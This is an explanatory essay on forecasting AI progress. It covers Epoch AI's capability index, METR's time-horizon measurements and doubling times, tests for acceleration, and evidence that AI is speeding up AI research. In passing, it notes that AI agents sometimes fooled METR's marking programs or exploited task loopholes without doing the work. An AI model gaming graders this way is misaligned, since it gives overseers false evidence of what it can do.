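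The forecasts were too high, although the researchers had warned that they might be too low, since most of the data came from before models learned to reason at length. Part of the error may come from setting the ceiling of the S-curve at 100%. OpenAI later found that about 16% of the problems were faulty, which suggests that the ceiling should have been lower.

For SWE-bench Verified, elicitation mattered more than the choice of axis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The low-elicitation forecast reached 90% in January 2028, almost two years after the high-elicitation forecast. The RE-Bench forecast was nearly impossible to refute because its interval spans almost eight years.

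### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

PC-1 works best when every model has taken the same tests. This is impossible over long periods, because old benchmarks saturate and nobody runs them on new models. An item response model gets around the problem. Educational testers developed the method to compare students who sat different exams. In the version that Epoch AI uses for AI, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

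score = 1/(1 + e^(−α_*b*(*C_m* − *D_b*)))

where *C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty and α_*b* is its slope. This has the same form as the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, a model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a steep one, it needs only about 13.

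Suppose models A and B score 50% and 88% on an easy benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1. Their capabilities are then 0 and 2, because 88% is 2 in logits. B scores 12%, or −2 in logits, on a harder benchmark with the same slope, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4. If model C scores 50% on it, C's capability is 4. A and C are on the same scale although they have no test in common. But if the harder benchmark had a slope of 2, its difficulty and C's capability would both be 3. A forecaster therefore needs several models that took both benchmarks to estimate the slopes.

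Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. They chose the values that came closest to reproducing all the scores. Many sets of values fit equally well, since adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. To fix one set, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They did not use release dates or compute in the estimates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

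The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same formula to newer data. It places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and now gives each of the other models a 90% interval.

A single capability score captures a lot about a model, but not everything. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, the photograph-location test. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) predicted the scores of 96 model configurations on four benchmarks of professional or agentic work. Release timing and scale explained 46% of the variation, the average score on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77%, and three separate capability factors explained 81%. All the models came from the same July 2026 snapshot, so the result shows that a combined score is good for filling in missing results, but not how well anyone can forecast next year's.

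### The trend to October 2028

Ho and colleagues found that the frontier had risen by about 0.55 units a year since 2023, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a difference of about one year's progress. The rate hardly changed when the researchers dropped benchmarks at random. Their extrapolation gives about 4.4 units by October 2028, which would exceed GPT-5's score by about three times the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

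They converted that number into METR's time horizon with a formula fitted to models that had both measures: horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58). The result was 17 weeks of 168 hours each, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. In 40-hour working weeks, the forecast is about 71 weeks, with an interval of 11 to 126.

The interval is wide, but it covers only error in the estimated growth rate. Three years of growth at 0.45 or 0.67 units a year takes GPT-5's score to 4.0 or 4.66, and the formula converts those scores into 2.6 and 30 weeks. The interval leaves out errors in the conversion and the possibility that the trend changes. Changing the starting date of the data can be enough to move the forecast outside the interval. When Ho and colleagues included the sparse data from before 2023, the rate fell to 0.42 units a year and the forecast score fell to about 3.8.

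So far, progress has been faster than the trend. The paper places two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.68 and 0.84 units below GPT-5, and the index sets that gap at 20 points, so the trend of 0.55 units a year is roughly 13 to 16 index points a year. Epoch AI puts the rise since the first reasoning models at 14 points a year. Fifteen months after GPT-5, the trend would have reached 166 to 170. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI has since added benchmarks and changed its statistical method.

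The same scale helps separate a date-based trend into the effects of more compute and better methods. Within three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, Ho and colleagues measured how much capability rose with compute. They then estimated that better methods add about 0.3 units a year, just over half the total yearly gain. The rest would require compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year, which is within the fourfold to sixfold range that Sarma and colleagues give. If compute stopped growing, progress might continue at about half its speed, although the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

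A forecast from compute alone gives dates that are too late, because the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, sixfold by the central estimate. At that rate, the 6×10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI projected in 2023 for human-level performance on BIG-Bench would have fallen to under 2×10²⁴ two years later. Estimates of this rate range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, so correcting for the bias adds a large uncertainty to the forecast.

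### Are the units equal?

Benchmark scores can't establish that the units of Epoch AI's index are equal, although Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. If we replace each capability *C* with *K* = e^*C*, and put ln *K* wherever *C* stood in the formula, every predicted score stays the same. No benchmark result could therefore favour one scale over the other, even though the frontier rises in a straight line by 0.55 units a year when measured in *C* and grows exponentially, by 73% a year, when measured in *K*.

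The size of a unit of capability depends on the curve assumed to link capability to benchmark scores. On a logistic curve, going from 80% to 90% takes twice as much added capability as going from 50% to 60%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which makes the two steps equal, and it fitted the data about as well. A forecaster who uses one curve shape for every benchmark also assumes that it is right for all of them. If it isn't, a change in the mix of benchmarks could look like a change in the speed of progress.

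METR's chart shows exponential growth and Epoch AI's shows a nearly straight line, but these are largely the same trend on different scales, because Epoch's capability index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Hours are equal units of task length, but each extra hour need not be an equal gain in ability. If it were, and if Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was near 16 hours, the nine months after GPT-5 would have brought about six times as much progress as all AI development up to GPT-5.

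This objection weakens any claim about the amount or pace of progress in general. Ho and colleagues estimate that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but that comparison holds only in their units. The same problem affects the prediction of "three more jumps" by 2028, and claims that AI capability is growing linearly, growing exponentially or speeding up, unless the speaker names the scale.

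Forecasts about fixed points don't depend on the index's units. For example, changing the units can't change the month in which a model reaches 90% on Cybench. It also can't change the order of the models or the date on which one overtakes a human group placed on the same scale. A forecaster can also use the index as an intermediate step and report the result as a benchmark score.

The choice of scale still affects such a forecast, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. A line through GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the original scale reaches 4.0 in October 2028, while a line through the same two models on the *K* scale reaches the equivalent of only 3.3. On a benchmark with difficulty 4 and slope 1, those values correspond to scores of about 50% and 33%. Unlike the question of equal units, the choice between these lines can be tested against later scores. For November 2026, the two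 lines give 3.2 and 2.9, while Claude Fable 5.2's 174 corresponds to roughly 3.5 to 3.7. Both lines were too low, but the one on the original scale was closer.

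## How firm is the time-horizon trend?

METR measures AI capability in hours of human work rather than in an arbitrary unit. A two-hour task is easy to picture, which helps explain why METR's time-horizon chart has become so influential. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. But a time horizon is an estimate from a statistical model. Forecasters need both the current horizon and its doubling time, and the doubling time is much better established than the horizon of any one model.

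### From stopwatch to doubling time

METR measures tasks by how long they take experts because AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills each step requires. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at a task.

METR begins by timing people on its tasks. Version 1.1 of the task suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours rather than two and a half. For 29% of the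 tasks, it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

METR then runs each AI agent on every task, usually six times, and a program marks the results. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent fooled the marking program without doing the work. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, for example, it is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. A success rate of 80% is 1.39 in logits, so the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes, which is 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter.

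Finally, METR fits its straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release date. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so they don't force the growth to look exponential.

A 50% horizon describes average success on tasks of that length, so a model may reliably complete some of them and reliably fail others. METR reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people predicts success well across the whole suite, but it leaves much of the variation among tasks of similar length unexplained.

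### Seven months, 4.3 months, 3.6 months

The seven-month estimate dates from March 2025. In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the suite, adding 73 tasks to the original 170, removing 15 and revising 53. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that agents could exploit. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-tested only 14 of its 33 models and kept the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time depends on both the suite and the year in which the line starts:

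| Models released since | Original suite, 170 tasks | Version 1.1, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The fall from seven months (196 days) to 4.3 months (131 days) therefore has two causes of about equal size. Starting in 2023 instead of 2019 accounts for 31 days, and changing the tasks accounts for the other 34, though the two task suites also cover slightly different sets of models.

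The new tasks made old models look weaker and recent ones stronger. The measured time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them. METR also moved its tests to new software, but this had much less effect. On the new suite, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

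In March 2026 METR corrected another mistake, this time in how it fitted the success curves. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives this as an example of a wider problem, which is that the results depend more on the analyst's choices as models succeed at more of the tasks. METR issued its warning about horizons above 16 hours in May.

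*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, puts the latest estimate at about 3.6 months. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

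These three figures are not directly comparable, though they look like a steady acceleration. METR changed the tasks each time, and it started the 4.3-month trend line four years later than the seven-month one. The newest figure, about 110 days, is within the 95% interval of 107 to 161 days that METR gave in January for models since 2023. It is also slower than the 89 days METR had already found for models since 2024.

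### How long until a model can do a month's work?

Forecasters often use a time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, as a milestone. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated to have a horizon of about 12 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings (log₂(167/12)). That would take 14 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, 16 months if it doubles every 4.3, and 27 months if it doubles every seven.

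The 12-hour figure is itself very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Repeating the calculation from each end of the interval gives these dates:

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | 3.6 months each | 4.3 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | August 2027 | November 2027 | January 2029 |
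| 12 hours | 3.8 | April 2027 | June 2027 | May 2028 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | July 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |

With a doubling time of 4.3 months, moving the starting point from one end of the interval to the other changes the forecast date by almost 16 months. With a 12-hour start, switching from the fastest doubling time to the slowest changes the date by less, 13 months. But errors in the starting point shift the date less when growth is fast. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months per doubling and 12 months at 3.6.

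The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 succeeded at most of the tasks METR could give it. The horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate drops to 50%. For a model this strong, that point is among the longest tasks, where there are few results, so a handful of extra successes or failures can move it a long way. METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs many times and recalculating the horizon each time. The interval extends further above the central estimate (a factor of 5.5) than below it (a factor of 2.3) because there are hardly any tasks long enough to rule out a very high horizon.

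This also makes it risky to estimate growth from two models released close together. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about five hours. The two models' estimates give a doubling time of two months, but METR's January interval for Opus 4.5 ran from just under three hours to just over twelve, so it overlaps considerably with the interval for Opus 4.6.

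A forecaster can reduce the problem by starting from the fitted line, which averages over many models, instead of from the latest model. METR did this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and projected a 167-hour horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Every date in the 12-hour row is before that range, even the one based on the original seven-month doubling time, because Opus 4.6 was well above the original line.

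### Whose hours, and at what work?

Even with plenty of long tasks, the level of the time horizons would depend on how METR measures human time. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, estimates that different conventions could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. For example, using the ordinary average of the times from successful attempts would make them about 25% longer. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, and people who already knew the project would finish faster than METR's contractors. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

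METR also treats each task's human time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, accounts for the uncertainty from having few attempts per task and from METR's estimates of the times for tasks that no person completed. This widens the intervals for the horizons by 14%. If METR's times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

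METR also leaves out failed human attempts when estimating how long tasks take. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish. Kwa says METR excludes these attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, counting the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which would turn a 12-hour horizon into one of roughly 15 to 18 hours.

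The differences between kinds of work are far larger. When METR applied the same method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision was poor. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields, so these gaps can be read as delays. A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which would take roughly two years at 4.3 months per doubling, or three to four years at seven months.

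For some work, the time a task takes a human may not predict a model's success at all. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming job and a model's chance of completing it, although price should be a decent proxy for hours. Kwa says he still doesn't know why. METR also found only a weak link between human time and success on tasks that involve understanding video. In such fields, a fitted horizon gives little information about what a model can do, and a forecaster should be wary of extrapolating it.

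The level also depends on the success rate required, and METR's data are much less informative about rates other than 50%. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a change at one end affects the other. Suppose the model with a horizon of 128 minutes improves only on long tasks, so that its horizon rises to 180 minutes and β falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Its 80% horizon then drops from 26 minutes to 16, although it has not become worse at any task. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude and finds that four different trend curves fit the data equally well.

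METR cannot yet measure a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### Why the doubling time survives these errors

Most of these problems multiply every horizon by roughly the same factor, which only moves the trend line up or down on a logarithmic scale. For example, if every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles. Each point on the chart then rises by one doubling, and the slope, which determines the doubling time, stays the same. This fits ErnestScribbler's results, in which the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An estimate of seven months would stay between 6.3 and 7.7 months.

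Random errors in individual task times largely cancel out. When METR added such errors to its data as a test, the results changed little.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the trend's slope, but a moderate error changes it only slightly because the tasks vary so widely in length. The longest take roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, or 13.3 doublings. Suppose METR's times are right for the shortest tasks but twice as long as they should be for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. One of the 13.3 doublings is then spurious, and a measured doubling time of 7 months should be 7.6 months. This is why Kwa stands by the long-run slope while saying he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

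### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans, *t*, makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ *t* in METR's formula with a function, *f*(log₂ *t*), whose shape they estimated from the data. The function is the same for all models and can rise at varying rates but never fall.

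Task difficulty turned out to rise fairly steadily with the time humans need, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that the new curve was better and not just more flexible, Nguyen and Fithian held out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results on them. Both versions of their method beat a version of METR's on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the methods gave almost the same success curves, so the choice of method hardly affects the horizons a forecaster would start from today.

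It does matter for the slope since 2023, because the models with horizons of a few minutes are from the GPT-4 era, where that line begins. On the flat stretch, a small difference in measured ability becomes a large difference in horizon, which may partly explain why the estimates for GPT-4 fell so far in version 1.1. Between the first GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the original suite and 6.5 times on the new one. About four-fifths of this apparent speed-up comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4, and the rest from the higher estimate for Opus 4.5.

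The re-analysis also shows that repeated runs add less information than they seem to. If runs were independent, as METR's curve implies, a model's runs on a given task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time, but this actually happens 83% of the time. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of six tasks, so only new tasks will narrow the intervals much.

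Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). This is good evidence that METR's chart tracks real progress on its tasks. But the ability estimates matched METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did, so METR's chart may be closer to an ability index labelled in hours than to a literal measure of task length.

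This is a problem for forecasts of a 167-hour horizon, because the longest tasks in version 1.1 take only about 30 hours. Beyond that, there could be another flat stretch, which models would cross quickly, or a steep one, which would slow them down. A forecaster can't tell which from a constant doubling time in the past, because the data behind the trend include no attempts at tasks that long.

### The error that could still tilt the line

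The people METR timed on the hardest tasks may have been more skilled than those it timed on the easy ones. Skilled engineers finish sooner, so METR would have recorded the hard tasks as shorter than they would be for its typical contractor. Horizons of recent models would then be too low compared with those of older models, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. METR says its contractors for software tasks had more experience than those for machine learning and cybersecurity, so skill does vary across the suite. ErnestScribbler could not test whether skill varies with difficulty and has asked METR for the data.

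A related weakness is that in version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a consistent error in these estimates, in either direction, could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Such an error matters more over a short period than over the whole trend. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every five months. The true doubling time would be 5.9 months if the estimates for long tasks, and Opus 4.5's horizon with them, are double what they should be, and 4.3 months if they are half.

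Errors of this size are smaller than the effect of choosing a different start date for the trend. With the same version 1.1 figures, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 89. Measuring more accurately how long human experts take on the tasks would not settle which period to use for forecasting the next two years.

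## Can forecasters tell when a trend has changed speed?

A trend line that starts in 2019 is based on more models than one that starts in 2024, but many of them come from an earlier era of AI development. If progress has changed speed since then, the longer record gives the wrong slope. The line from 2024 describes current methods better, but it rests on only a handful of frontier models, so a few unusually good ones may make progress appear to have sped up when it hasn't.

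In January 2026, Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted what the longest time horizon would be at the end of the year. The leading model's horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra forecast 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, and put only a 20% chance on more than about 40. Doubling every four months would have given almost 50. METR had already suggested a doubling time of three to five months for 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, notes that only six data points supported it. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a horizon of about 12 hours, Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative.

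### How many releases does it take?

Suppose a capability index has been rising by 15 points a year. A new frontier model comes out every three months, and models typically land 3 points above or below the trend. The rate then doubles to 30 points a year. The standard error of a fitted slope is σ/√Σ(*t* − *t̄*)², where σ is the scatter of the models, *t* is each release date in years and *t̄* is the average date. On average, a forecaster who fits a line to the new models alone will find:

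| Releases on the new trend | Time from first to last | Slope, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | 30 ± 17 |
| 4 | 9 months | 30 ± 11 |
| 5 | 12 months | 30 ± 7 |
| 7 | 18 months | 30 ± 4 |

After three releases, the interval still includes the old rate of 15. A smaller change takes longer to detect. If the rate had risen by only 30%, to 19.5, the forecaster would need about seven releases, or a year and a half. These figures are optimistic, because they depend on the forecaster knowing the size of the scatter and the date of the change. Someone who searches the record for a likely date will sometimes find a break in a steady trend.

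The frontier can also speed up even if no developer does. If one company's best model scores 140 and improves by 10 points a year, and a rival's scores 135 and improves by 20, the rival takes the lead after six months and the frontier then rises by 20 points a year instead of 10. Something similar has happened with revenue. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased.

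### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for a change of speed in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third was a line that could bend once, at a date estimated from the data. The other five all accelerated, ranging from slightly faster than a straight line to a hyperbola.

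To compare the curves, Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation, a series of backtests in which the fitted data grow by one point each time. For the capabilities index, the first window ended in June 2024. Epoch AI decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each window, which was long enough to be a real forecast but short enough to test on a limited record. It also prepared the data in four ways, some of which gave every day a score so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same each time.

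Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across these three. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump, and their line was also two to three times as steep as the line for other models. Forecasters need to separate the jump from the slope because a jump worth six months of progress brings every later date forward by six months, while a steeper slope brings distant dates forward by more than near ones.

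Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate because several accelerating curves predicted well on each measure. It tested how secure its rankings of the curves were by leaving out one model, or one block of days, at a time, and it kept any curve that beat the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials. Six-month forecasts can't separate such curves well. If one curve rises by a steady 15 points a year and another starts at that rate but speeds up by 5 points a year each year, they are only 0.6 points apart after six months and 10 points apart after two years.

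The two lines also succeeded partly because of hindsight. In June 2024, no one outside the AI companies had results from a reasoning model to fit, because OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until that September. By the time Epoch AI chose where to split the data, in 2026, the importance of reasoning models was obvious. The study is therefore better evidence that the trend changed speed than that a forecaster could have detected the change early enough to use it.

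The cause of the break is also unclear. Around the same time, developers began to use more computing power for each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), and taught models to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI groups all of these changes under the label "reasoning". The cause matters for forecasts because the gains from some of these changes may run out. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast pace came from scaling up reinforcement learning cheaply, while it was still a small part of training budgets, and predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. Even if that happens, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend would have. METR's November estimate of about 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown, but a line fitted to several years of models would be slow to show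 one.

Whether a trend appears to have slowed at all can depend on the success rate used to measure it. Readers of the post observed that METR's 80% horizons seemed to return to their earlier slope after OpenAI's o3, while the 50% horizons kept climbing at the faster rate. This is weak evidence because METR's data are a poor guide to 80% horizons, but it is a reason not to infer a change in trend from a single chart.

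WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such limits. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in speed. The three measures that did show acceleration are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a program can mark the answers and developers can train directly on the results. The study doesn't support assuming a two- to threefold speed-up for work that is harder to mark.

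### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

People developed reasoning models as a new method, but AI could also speed up the trend by doing part of the research itself, so that each better model helps to produce the next one sooner. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic from August to October 2026, using about fifteen staff interviews and access to internal data, and reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

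The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit about equally well. This is the problem of unequal units again, since stretching the upper part of the scale makes recent progress look faster.

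Anthropic's relatively slow stretch before late 2025 may also make the later increase look larger than it was. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Outsiders had less evidence than METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change of slope. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A forecaster who sees only released models will usually notice a break later than the company that caused it.

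METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, while other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the rate of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that better methods supply 55% of progress (0.3 of 0.55 units a year). If that is right and compute keeps growing as before, methods would have to improve 1.55/0.55, or 2.8, times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, and a 2.8-fold speed-up needs about eight times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers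 use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times the labour.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold, but METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. The estimate of ten is also sensitive to its assumptions. If labour had a weight of 30% instead of 50%, the same speed-up in methods would take about 31 times the labour.

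Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR's conclusion therefore rests partly on evidence that outsiders can't see, and they have to take much of it as expert judgement. The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold at twice the earlier pace. In August, the company said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one indicator implied 1.97, according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. Benchmark trends can't settle whether they had, because the plausible ratios run from 1.1 to 2.9.

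### Does Google's finding contradict METR's?

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

The two findings can both be true because they concern different companies and describe different things. METR's lower ratio for all developers together would be consistent with Anthropic having sped up more than its rivals. METR's ratio also describes scores on well-specified tasks, while Google's finding describes the whole research process, which can stay slow if the parts that still need people delay the rest. Google may also have looked too early, since a steeper slope shows only after several releases.

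In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is harder to reconcile with the October report, but the newspaper defines the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. AI could do much of that work without changing the overall pace of progress if it only made up for problems getting harder. Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't measure that pace, but it is a reason to check Google's next few models against its old trend.

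### Forecasting when the slope may change

Take a target 30 index points above the best model of December 2026. At the old rate of 15 points a year, models reach it in two years. METR's various ratios give very different dates:

| Assumption | Time to target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 24 months | December 2028 |
| 1.1 times the old rate | 22 months | October 2028 |
| One-off jump of 7.5 points, then the old rate | 18 months | June 2028 |
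| 1.4 times the old rate | 17 months | May 2028 |
| 1.9 times the old rate | 13 months | January 2028 |
| 2.9 times the old rate | 8 months | August 2027 |

A careful forecaster keeps several of these possibilities and weights them by how well each method did in backtests. If a line through the long record typically missed by 4 points at six months and a line through recent models missed by 2, weighting by the inverse of the squared error gives them 20% and 80%. The forecast is then a 20% chance of a date around December 2028, at the old rate, and an 80% chance of one around December 2027, at double that rate. Averaging the two dates gives February 2028, which neither line predicts, so it is better to report the whole spread. With so few models, the weights are also uncertain, and a single release can change which line did best, so it is safer to move the weights some way towards equal.

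Backtests also can't properly account for a mechanism that has only just begun to operate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures as showing that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive model-based forecast. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

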